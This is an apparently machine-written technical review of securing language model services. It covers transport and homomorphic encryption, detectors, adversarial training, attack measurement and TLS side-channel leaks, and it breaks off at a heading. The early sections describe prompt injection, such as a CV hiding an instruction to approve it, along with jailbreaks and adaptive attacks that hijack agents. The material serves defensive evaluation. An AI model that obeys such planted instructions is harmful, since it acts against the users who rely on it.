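# Encryption, anomaly detection and adversarial training as security measures for language model services: the evidence

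## The three measures and how their security claims are tested

A language model service uses a large language model to answer text requests over the internet. The model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, runs on the provider's computers and writes its answer one word fragment at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort a company's mail all work this way. People send them medical questions, contracts and source code, and a small number try to get help with crimes.

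Researchers and providers commonly propose three kinds of measure to secure language model services. Encryption makes prompts and answers unreadable to outsiders and, in its more ambitious forms, to the provider as well. Anomaly detection looks for suspicious prompts and outputs so that the service can block or report them. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks designed against it so that it learns to resist them. These measures address different threats, so even a perfect implementation of one can leave a service vulnerable to attacks that only another would stop.

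### The path of a request

When a user types a prompt to an assistant that can read their mail, their device sends it across the network under transport encryption (TLS), which protects data travelling between two machines. A machine at the edge of the provider's data centre removes that encryption. Software on the server joins the prompt to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the application, and passes the whole text to the model. The model may answer at once, or it may call a tool, for instance to search the web or open a message. If it calls a tool, the result goes back into the model's input and the model runs again. An agent is a system that repeats this loop until it has finished a task. The server then sends the answer back to the user, again under TLS.

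An eavesdropper on the network could be someone on the same wireless connection, an internet company or a state agency. The eavesdropper can see the size and timing of encrypted packets, though not their content. Engineers call by-products that leak information in this way side channels.

The provider holds the text in readable form from the moment TLS ends. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of its own cloud AI system, explains that large models on a server need unencrypted access to the request, which rules out the end-to-end encryption that messaging apps use. This matters even if the provider is honest. Apple's examples include a traffic-handling machine that records thousands of requests during a troubleshooting session, an administrator who copies user data while backing up a failing server, and criminals who steal an administrator's credentials.

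A malicious user attacks through the service's normal interface with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained or configured it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the capability behind such attacks query access, which means the attacker needs only the ability to send prompts.

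A third party can attack without contacting the service. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a model processes for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction, so the victim is the recruiter, a legitimate user. This can happen because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Database software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which engineers could fix because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever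 fully fix the flaw.

### Which measure reaches which attacker

| Attacker | Encryption | Detection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | TLS hides the content; size and timing may leak | No protection | No protection |
| Provider, its staff, or a thief with their credentials | TLS gives no protection; other forms try to | No protection, and logs add exposure | No protection |
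| Malicious user | No protection | Can flag or block prompts and answers | Can make refusals harder to break |
| Third party who plants text | No protection | Can flag planted instructions | Can make the model likelier to ignore them |

Two technologies aim to protect data on the provider's side, where TLS does not. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Confidential hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove to a remote user which software it runs. Neither addresses users who ask for harmful help, because encryption protects their requests and the answers like any others.

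*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), an article about break-ins to computer networks, separates two strategies for detecting attacks. Anomaly detection treats everything unusual as suspect, so it may catch new attacks. Signature detection looks for behaviour defined in advance as bad and tends to miss new attacks. Tools for language models draw on both strategies. Some flag statistically unusual text. Many others are classifiers, models trained on harmful and harmless examples to score a prompt, an output or a whole exchange as one or the other. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of such tools, sorts them by whether they check the prompt before it reaches the model, the numbers the model computes as it works, or the answer it produces. An activation probe is a small classifier that checks those numbers.

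Detection and encryption also conflict. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Apple set out to eliminate such logs. The conflict is even greater under FHE, because a filter that runs on encrypted prompts produces an encrypted result, which normally only the user can decrypt.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. The classic version comes from image recognition, where Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set it out as a two-sided problem:

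minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's internal settings and δ a change to the image within a small permitted size. The inner step searches for the change that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that damage. The method is harder to apply to text because an attacker can rewrite the entire prompt, so the set of permitted changes has no obvious limit.

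### Measuring attacks

An encryption scheme rests on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a feasible time. If the problem really is that hard and the software has no side channel, the scheme also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Anomaly detection and adversarial training have no comparable foundation. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences for machine learning "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", and the evidence for these defences comes from people attacking the system and counting how many attacks succeed.

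Tests usually report the attack success rate, which can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose testers put each of 100 forbidden questions to a model 50 times. They can report the share of the 5,000 attempts that worked, or the share of the 100 questions for which at least one attempt worked, which may be many times larger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the two rates diverge. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which researchers scored their own attack on the best of 392 answers and a rival attack on a single answer, then concluded that theirs was more effective.

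Repeated attempts matter just as much for agents. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported an experiment with five malicious tasks planted in material the agent read. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when each attack had 25 tries, and the second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry freely.

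Testers also have to decide what counts as a success, and they usually leave this to another model, the judge. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate will on average be:

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × a + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. The test prompts can also be flawed. The researchers reviewed ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities in a published test set and found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy in question, so a success rate on the other nine has little to do with safety.

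### Measuring alarms

Testers evaluate detectors with three other metrics. Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Testers can measure recall and the false-positive rate on any labelled collection of prompts, but precision also depends on the share of requests in real traffic that are harmful, which is usually very small.

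Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a detector has 90% recall. It catches 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds good, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Precision is then 90 out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9%. With a false-positive rate of 0.05% the false alarms fall to about 500 and precision rises to about 15%. In general, for a harmful share h, recall r and false-positive rate f:

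precision = h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

In this example, f would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless requests, for even half of the alarms to be genuine. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 1%.

People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated its effect for a small computer network with a million log records and two attempted break-ins a day. At 100 false alarms a day, even if the detector caught every break-in, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm system once about half of its alarms are false.

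The harm from low precision depends on what the service does with flagged requests. If it blocks them automatically, a 1% false-positive rate means wrongly refusing 10,000 of every million legitimate requests. If staff must read every flagged exchange, they can't keep up. A provider can also send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate second check. If that check clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps all the correct flags, the combined false-positive rate drops from 1% to 0.05%, and the slower check runs on only about 1% of traffic.

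The 90% recall used in this example's arithmetic holds only for harmful requests like those in the test set. An attacker who can try again will look for kinds that the detector misses.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, collected before the defence existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows of the defence and adjusts to it. Athalye and colleagues required the attacker to design the attack after the defenders had fully specified the defence, limited only by the stated threat model, which describes what an attacker can know and do. They thought that any convincing threat model should let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send it queries. They also noted that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A static test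 can therefore provide strong evidence that a defence fails but only weak evidence that it works.

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers retested defences against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier name the wrong object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they tested. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. The claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training, held, although the stronger defence still classified only 47% of attacked images correctly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences, whose developers had already tried adaptive tests of their own.

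Defences for language models have repeated much of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers twelve defences that did not withstand adaptive attackers, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. In the CAISI experiments, which used an agent built on a model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Attacks that testers developed for that model succeeded in 81% of cases, on tasks that were not used to develop the attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that injection defences with low attack success rates against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks when the attacker could observe the outcomes and revise.

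An adaptive test is not necessarily a hard one, though. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people cannot automate adaptive attacks and must tailor them to each defence. Newer benchmarks automate them anyway, and in *AutoDojo* (2026) the generated attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed ones against weak defences, partly because the benchmark's rules forbid reusing the known attacks. A low attack success rate on an adaptive test is strong evidence only if the attackers put in a lot of effort. Inventors testing their own defence have limited time and little reason to want it broken. Red-teaming, in which a developer pays or invites people to break a system to measure and repair it, can involve far more effort. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 400 participants who made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on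 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others.

### What protection costs

A service that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a security figure means little without a figure for the same system's drawbacks. Wang and colleagues propose three figures for the drawbacks of detectors. Extra delay is the average response time with the detector minus the average without it. Memory overhead is the same difference in peak memory on the graphics processors that run the model. The false-positive rate measures how often the detector wrongly flags honest users' requests.

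Filters may also remove harmless text that an agent needs to finish its job, a loss that refusal counts don't measure. *AutoDojo* found that two filters reduced agents' usefulness by a quarter to a half. Adversarial training adds no component to the running service, but it requires computing power beforehand and can make the model less capable or too quick to refuse. Encryption doesn't restrict what users can ask, but it has other drawbacks. TLS adds little overhead, but confidential hardware requires particular processors, and FHE requires so much computation that delay is the main obstacle.

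Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together and plotting defences on the same graph to compare them. A defence that provides more security than another with no loss of accuracy is the better choice. If it provides more security but less accuracy, the choice depends on what the service is for and which attacker poses the greatest threat to it.

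## Homomorphic encryption: running Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts

Unlike TLS, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would keep a prompt encrypted even while the model processes it. Craig Gentry described the first plausible scheme in 2009. Most FHE work on language models uses CKKS, which Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song proposed in 2016. It handles approximate arithmetic on real numbers, the kind neural networks need.

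The usual test case for a large model in 2026 is Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 8 billion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and 32 layers that process the text one after another. It is small compared with the models behind commercial chat services, but the fastest systems still need about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors (GPUs) to process a short encrypted prompt. Most published times for generating each further word fragment of the answer are in the tens of seconds.

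### How a server computes on a prompt it cannot read

The client, meaning the user's own device, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. In Llama-3-8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The client encrypts the embeddings and sends them to the server with a set of evaluation keys, which the server needs for some operations but can't use to decrypt anything. The client keeps the secret key.

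A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (a, b), as Ahn, Kim and Choi (2026) explain in *FHE & Cheddar*, a tutorial on the scheme:

b = a × s + Δ × m + e

Here m is the message, s the secret key, a a random value, Δ a scaling factor and e a small random error. Anyone who knows s can compute b − a × s, divide by Δ and recover m almost exactly. The term a × s hides the message from anyone who doesn't know s, and the error makes it very hard to work out s from many pairs of a and b.

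A toy version with whole numbers shows how a server can add two numbers it doesn't know. Let s = 7 and Δ = 100. To encrypt 3, the client picks a = 12 and e = 1 and gets b = 84 + 300 + 1 = 385. To encrypt 5, it picks a = 20 and e = −2 and gets b = 140 + 500 − 2 = 638. The server adds the two pairs and returns (32, 1023). The client computes 1023 − 32 × 7 = 799, divides by 100 and gets 7.99, which is close enough to 8.

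Numbers this small offer no security. In practice a, b and s are polynomials. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, use polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, and each coefficient can be hundreds or thousands of bits long. This makes encrypted data bulky. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a 1 MB message becomes a 24 MB ciphertext.

One ciphertext of that size has 32,768 slots, each of which can hold one number. A prompt of 128 tokens comes to 524,288 numbers, enough to fill 16 ciphertexts. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate one, which shifts all its numbers by a fixed number of slots. It can also add unencrypted numbers to a ciphertext or multiply the ciphertext by them, which helps a great deal because the server keeps the model's weights unencrypted.

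A language model mostly multiplies lists of numbers by tables of weights, and a server can do this on encrypted lists using addition, multiplication and rotation. For example, multiplying the encrypted list (5, 6) by a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) should give (1 × 5 + 2 × 6, 3 × 5 + 4 × 6), or (17, 39). The server first multiplies the list, entry by entry, by the table's main diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the list to (6, 5), multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (12, 15). Finally, it adds the two results to get (17, 39).

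The arrangement of numbers in the slots, called packing, greatly affects speed. Fan and colleagues first adapted the packing from THOR, a 2025 system built for BERT, an older and much smaller language model. One layer of Llama-3-8B then took about 59 seconds, including about 28 to convert the unencrypted weights into the required form. Their own system, Themis, arranges the data so that the server can reuse converted weights for several ciphertexts. In the layer they measured, conversion time fell from 30.3 seconds to 1.1.

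### Levels and bootstrapping

When the server multiplies two ciphertexts, their scaling factors multiply and the errors grow. The server then rescales the result, which cuts off the noisiest digits but leaves less room for further multiplications. Cryptographers measure this room in levels. Each multiplication in a sequence uses up one level, and a ciphertext with no levels left can't be multiplied again.

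Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, use settings that leave 13 levels for computation. Running Llama would use these up quickly. In the most precise configuration that Fan and colleagues tested, the steps that approximate Llama's nonlinear functions use an average of 43 levels per layer, and the model has 32 layers.

Bootstrapping restores most of a ciphertext's levels. The client encrypts a copy of its secret key and includes it in the evaluation keys. The server uses this copy to run, in effect, the decryption procedure under encryption, so the message stays unreadable throughout. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message with slightly more error.

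Bootstrapping is by far the slowest operation. Kanpak and Unat measured 368 milliseconds per bootstrap on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and reported that it takes a thousand times as long as a multiplication. They ran GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, which needed 1,072 bootstraps per token even after heavy optimisation. At 368 milliseconds each, these account for about 395 of the 544 seconds needed to produce one token. Better software makes bootstrapping much faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.8 milliseconds per bootstrap on an H100, although with different encryption settings.

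After the last layer, the server holds an encrypted score for every token in the model's vocabulary. In most systems it sends these scores to the client, which decrypts them, picks the next token, encrypts that token's embedding and sends it back for another pass through the model. The client must therefore stay online until the answer is complete.

Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE, also picks each token under encryption, so the client can send a prompt, disconnect and collect the answer later. The server must process every entry in the vocabulary, since otherwise it would reveal which one it had picked. Leaving the choice to the client would save only 2.2% of the server's time per token, and the client would have to stay online for 4.7 hours to generate 16 tokens.

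### Turning softmax, normalisation and SiLU into polynomials

A server that can only add and multiply can only compute polynomials, and three parts of Llama are not polynomials. Softmax converts scores for the relevance of earlier tokens into positive weights that add up to one, using exponentials and a division. Normalisation brings a list of numbers to a standard size by dividing it by a square root. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and nearly blocks large negative ones:

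SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

Near zero, the polynomial x/2 + x²/4 comes close to SiLU. At x = 1 it gives 0.75, and the true value is 0.73. Further out it fails. At x = 4 it gives 6 against a true value of 3.93, and at x = −4 it gives 2 where SiLU is about −0.07. A polynomial of higher degree can follow the function over a wider range. Fan and colleagues cite a standard bound for the degree d that is sufficient:

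d ≥ h × (C / τ)^(1/s)

In this bound, h is half the width of the interval, τ is the largest error allowed, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the width of the interval doubles the degree in the bound. Very smooth functions need a lower degree than this, but they too need a higher degree on a wider interval. Higher-degree polynomials also use more levels because they require more multiplications in a row, at least six for degree 64. For SiLU in Llama-3-8B, Fan and colleagues needed an average degree of 64 at an error limit of 2^(−12), or about 0.0002. When they relaxed the limit to 0.02, the average degree fell to 23.

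Outliers, the few numbers inside a language model that are many times larger than the rest, add computation for the same reason. All slots of a ciphertext go through the same polynomial, so a single outlier requires a higher-degree polynomial for thousands of ordinary values too. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduced the outliers in Llama-2-7B with two techniques developed for unencrypted models.

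One technique spreads an outlier over many positions by a geometric rotation, not a shift of slots. For example, a suitable rotation turns (0, 0, 0, 10) into (5, −5, −5, 5). In a list of 4,096 numbers, a lone outlier can shrink by a factor of 64. Engineers can build most of these rotations into the neighbouring weights beforehand, and those add no encrypted work. The other technique addresses tokens near the start of a text that attract far too much attention and produce huge values. Park and colleagues put a fixed prefix before the prompt to absorb this attention. Because the prefix is public and the same for every user, the server can process it once, without encryption.

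Softmax needs more than one polynomial. Several systems compute it for scaled-down scores, where the exponential is easy to approximate, and then work back up with an identity:

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

The server can compute the softmax of (4, 0) by starting from the softmax of (1, 0), which is (0.731, 0.269). Squaring both weights and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives (0.881, 0.119), the softmax of (2, 0). A second round gives (0.982, 0.018), the softmax of (4, 0). In Themis, most layers of Llama-3-8B need two such rounds, but the last layer needs five. Each round adds a bootstrap and a division that has to be approximated.

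Engineers have to fix all the intervals in advance because the server can't read the values it is processing. Fan and colleagues measured the ranges on sample texts and widened them by a factor of 1.2. Two general collections of English text gave similar ranges, but this doesn't guarantee that every prompt will stay within them. If a value falls outside its interval, the polynomial can be as inaccurate as x/2 + x²/4 is at 4, and the server can't detect the error.

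The approximations seem to do little harm in normal use. When Fan et al. replaced the functions with polynomials, perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They ran this test without encryption and on only 1,016 tokens. They left the encrypted model's perplexity blank in their preprint, although three encrypted runs on another prompt all produced the expected next token. You et al. found a relative error of only 0.00035 in the decrypted output of their model's last layer.

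### Running times in 2026

A language model first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, which also produces the first token of the answer, and then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the entire text again for each new token. Packing methods from earlier encrypted systems couldn't handle a cache that grows with every token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a packing method that can.

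With the cache in place, the nonlinear functions take more than 70% of the time per token. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) computes some of them in another encryption scheme, TFHE, which encrypts single numbers and can look up the value of any function in a table. The speedup depends on which steps use TFHE. A softmax over 1,024 scores took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE for both nonlinear steps, and 22.2 seconds with TFHE for the division and CKKS for the rest.

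| System | Model | Hardware | Encrypted tokens | Phase | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 × RTX 4090 | Last 128 of 4,096 | Reading | 85 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 × RTX 4090 | Last 128 of 4,096, plus the answer | Producing | 33 s per token |
| THOR's packing, adapted by Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 × H100 | All 128 | Reading | 1,651.9 s |
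| Themis, Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 × H100 | All 128 | Reading | 366.4 s |
| TurboFHE, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 × H100 | 128, after 2 public ones | Reading | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 × H100 | 128, after 2 public ones | Reading | 25.3 s |
| Cachemir, Yu, Soto and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Whole text | Producing | Under 100 s per token |
| ROSETTA, Yu, Ding and colleagues | Up to Llama-3-8B | Compared with Cachemir | Whole text | Producing | 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir |
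| AR-HE, Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 × H100 | Whole text | Producing | 544 s per token |

These times are hard to compare directly because the GPUs, the models and the share of the prompt that is encrypted all differ. Themis reports only the server's time, which excludes the client's encryption. TurboFHE runs only 3.7 times as fast on eight H100s as on one, because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs spend time exchanging data.

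For a chat, the time per token matters most. A 200-token answer (about 150 words) would take nearly two hours at 33 seconds per token and five and a half hours at 100 seconds. An ordinary service delivers the same answer in a few seconds. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, a survey by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), puts the overall gap between encrypted and unencrypted inference at roughly four orders of magnitude, which turns one second of computation into almost three hours.

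Only 20% of the implementations in the survey run a standard model, with no retraining or replaced parts, while keeping the entire prompt encrypted. The rest simplify the task. Some researchers replace softmax with a function that takes less computation and retrain the model. Park and colleagues leave the model unchanged but process 3,968 of the 4,096 input tokens unencrypted.

Park and colleagues consider this a sensible compromise. Their conference slides call encrypting the whole pipeline impractical because conversations now include long histories, retrieved documents and long reasoning. In their example, a user asks openly about tea shops in Taipei and encrypts only the last message, which says where they will be and when. This works only if users recognise which part of a conversation is sensitive and that part fits into about 100 words. Someone who discusses symptoms openly and encrypts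 only their name and address may still reveal a lot to the provider.

Services that search documents or call tools are harder to protect, because the search must also work on an encrypted query. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found no design that keeps the whole pipeline confidential, from query to answer.

### What the security proof covers

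The proofs for these systems assume an honest-but-curious server, which runs the agreed computation correctly but may analyse everything it receives. Kanpak and Unat show that such a server can't feasibly distinguish the user's ciphertexts from encryptions of zero, so it learns nothing about the content of the prompt or the answer.

The proof's central assumption is that recovering s from pairs like (a, b) is hard when the pairs contain small errors. Cryptographers call this problem ring learning with errors. It belongs to the family of lattice problems on which the US government's 2024 standards for quantum-resistant encryption are partly based. Kanpak and Unat note that every FHE deployment that uses bootstrapping also assumes it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret key under itself.

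The proof does not cover a server that departs from the protocol. Such a server could run a cheaper model than the user paid for, or tamper with the answer, and the encryption would not reveal it. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, along with side channels and denial of service. They also treat prompt length and running time as public. Kanpak and Unat exclude side channels in timing and memory access, arguing that their server performs the same operations whatever the prompt contains.

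None of these systems encrypts the model's weights, which the server holds in readable form. An attacker who breaks into the server can therefore copy the model, though not read the prompts. The encryption also doesn't stop misuse, because the provider can't scan encrypted text.

CKKS can also expose the secret key when users share decrypted results. In the toy example, the client decrypted (32, 1023) and got 799, or 7.99 after scaling. If the user posts 7.99 in a bug report, anyone who has the ciphertext can compute 1023 − 799 = 224 and divide by 32 to get 7, the secret key. The attack works because the result includes a small error, which an exact scheme would remove before reporting 8.

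A similar attack works on real CKKS ciphertexts if the attacker obtains the decrypted numbers. Kanpak and Unat avoid it because their client never sends decrypted results back to the server. An application that passes raw scores to other programs, or logs them where the provider can see them, would need extra protection.

### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation is an older alternative to FHE. It lets two or more parties compute a result together without showing one another their data. A common technique is secret sharing. To share the number 7, the client might pick a random number, say 19, give it to one party and give −12 to another. The shares add up to 7, but neither reveals anything by itself. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares of them.

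Functions such as softmax require the parties to exchange messages. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, describes how client and server compute each layer together, using special cryptographic protocols for the nonlinear parts. This approach avoids bootstrapping and can handle fairly large models, but it shifts the load to the network. Fan and colleagues name the volume of data and the constant interaction as the main obstacles to deployment.

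The quality of the connection therefore matters a great deal. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines CKKS with multi-party computation, includes tests on four simulated networks. A message and its reply take 0.3 milliseconds on the fastest network and 80 milliseconds on the slowest. A protocol that needed 1,000 exchanges in sequence would spend 0.3 seconds waiting on the fastest and 80 seconds on the slowest.

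Some designs spare the client this work by dividing the shares among several servers. Users then have to trust the operators not to collude, because operators who pooled their shares could reconstruct every prompt. FHE requires no such trust and uses only one server.

*Inference*, a guide to Zama's software, describes a compromise in which the server computes the linear layers on encrypted data, and the client decrypts the intermediate results and computes attention and the other nonlinear functions itself. This removes the need to approximate those functions with polynomials, but client and server exchange about 2.2 to 18 MB per token, depending on the model. For a 200-token answer, this is 440 MB to 3.6 GB. The client also sees the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, from which it could in principle calculate the weights, so the method is a poor fit for a provider that wants to keep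 its model secret.

### How fast the gap is closing

Encrypted inference has recently become much faster, and much of the improvement comes from software alone. THOR, published in 2025, took 602 seconds to run BERT on one Nvidia A100 GPU. TurboFHE takes 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. On a single H100, Llama-3-8B takes 1,651.9 seconds to process 128 input tokens with THOR's packing and 94.5 seconds with TurboFHE, which also uses newer algorithms from Park and colleagues.

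The slides by Park and colleagues contain even better figures. They list 15 seconds for reading 128 encrypted tokens on eight RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards, compared with 134 seconds for *Cerium* (2025), a rival system, on eight of Nvidia's much more expensive B200s. They also list "1s TBT", which usually stands for time between tokens. If that describes the same set-up, a 200-token answer would take less than four minutes, but the slides don't show how the team got from 33 seconds to one.

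The longer trend is less encouraging. According to Ahn and colleagues, bootstrapping became 7.9 times faster per year during a period of rapid progress, but the annual speedup has since fallen to 1.8 times, which they label "saturation". A gap of four orders of magnitude would take about four and a half years to close at the old rate and nearly 16 at the new one. These estimates are rough because they leave out other improvements, such as the better packing that accounts for most of Themis's gain. Unencrypted inference is also getting faster, and encrypted inference has to improve more quickly than that to narrow the gap.

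Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that encrypted inference on large models is now feasible as an algorithm but "operationally impractical for many human-facing applications". *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) also describes existing systems as far from practical deployment. The published times per token support both assessments for chat.

Lim and colleagues point out that users can get strong privacy without FHE by running a model on their own device, if the developer has released the weights and the device is powerful enough. Llama-3-8B meets both conditions for many people, since its weights are public and a good laptop can run it. FHE would be most useful for models that are secret or too large to run on a user's own device, but nobody has shown that it works at a usable speed for those models. Confidential hardware is much faster, but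 users have to trust the chip.

Tasks with very short outputs are more realistic. If a hospital wants a yes-or-no answer about a 100-word note, the model only has to read the note once and generate one token, which takes about 20 seconds on eight GPUs. If the notes can wait overnight, even a single H100 may be acceptable. It takes 94.5 seconds per note, or roughly 900 notes per day.

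## Transport encryption: what packet sizes and timing reveal about a chat

Transport encryption (TLS), which secures most web traffic, hides the content of a chat from eavesdroppers but not the size and timing of its packets. When a service sends its answer a few letters at a time, packet size and timing can reveal the chat's topic.

### What TLS hides and what it leaves visible

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the user's device and the server agree on a set of algorithms and the server proves its identity with a certificate. They then set up a shared key using public-key cryptography, which lets two parties with no prior shared secret agree on one even if others can monitor the connection. From then on they encrypt everything with a symmetric cipher, a much faster algorithm that uses the same key at both ends. TLS also detects attempts to alter the data in transit.

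Unlike FHE, TLS protects the text only until it reaches the server. On the way there, the cipher scrambles it but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as a formula:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

C is a small constant. Some ciphers round sizes up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which hides small differences, but AES-GCM and ChaCha20, two of the most common in TLS, don't.

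For a downloaded file, the formula reveals only the total size. It reveals far more about a chatbot's answer, because chatbots stream each token as soon as the model produces it. Suppose the encryption and the surrounding data add 200 bytes to every token, and an eavesdropper sees packets of 205, 211, 203 and 208 bytes. The tokens must then be 5, 11, 3 and 8 characters long, which fits "Money laundering is illegal" if each space counts as part of the word after it. Thousands of other sentences fit too, but an answer of several hundred tokens leaves a much more distinctive pattern.

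The time between packets also reveals information about a chat. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a smaller, faster model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses. Predictable text arrives faster because more of the guesses are correct.

Researchers demonstrated several of these leaks in 2024, on services that have changed a good deal since. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky reconstructed plausible versions of chatbots' answers from token lengths. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used the total response time to estimate how many tokens an answer had, which can reveal the language of a translation. According to an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, Carlini and Nasr used timing to recognise the topic of a chat with more than 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could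 tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language.

### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out chats about one topic, the legality of money laundering. A language model wrote 100 phrasings of the question, most of them variations on "Is money laundering illegal?", and they sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models from across the industry. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, each sent once. They also added random extra spaces to make every request unique, so that stored answers to earlier requests wouldn't distort the timing.

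The researchers recorded only the sizes of the encrypted records and the time between them. For each of the 28 models, they trained three types of classifier to distinguish chats about money laundering from other chats, and tested them on 20 phrasings held out of the training data.

Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each chat a score, and the eavesdropper flags chats that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the target chats (higher recall) but usually adds false alarms (lower precision). The area summarises precision over all thresholds. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and random guessing gets about 50% here because roughly half of the test chats were on the target topic.

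McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%, but their table of results shows 13 models at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. Mistral Large scored 100.0% after rounding. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 81.9% to 84.0%, and Amazon's Nova Lite scored lowest, at 71.2%.

Packet sizes revealed more than timing on most services. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100.0% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone. Raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, made no statistically significant difference. In an extended test on GPT-4o with 121,111 recorded chats, all three of the eavesdropper's classifiers were still improving as the training data grew.

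### One chat in 10,000

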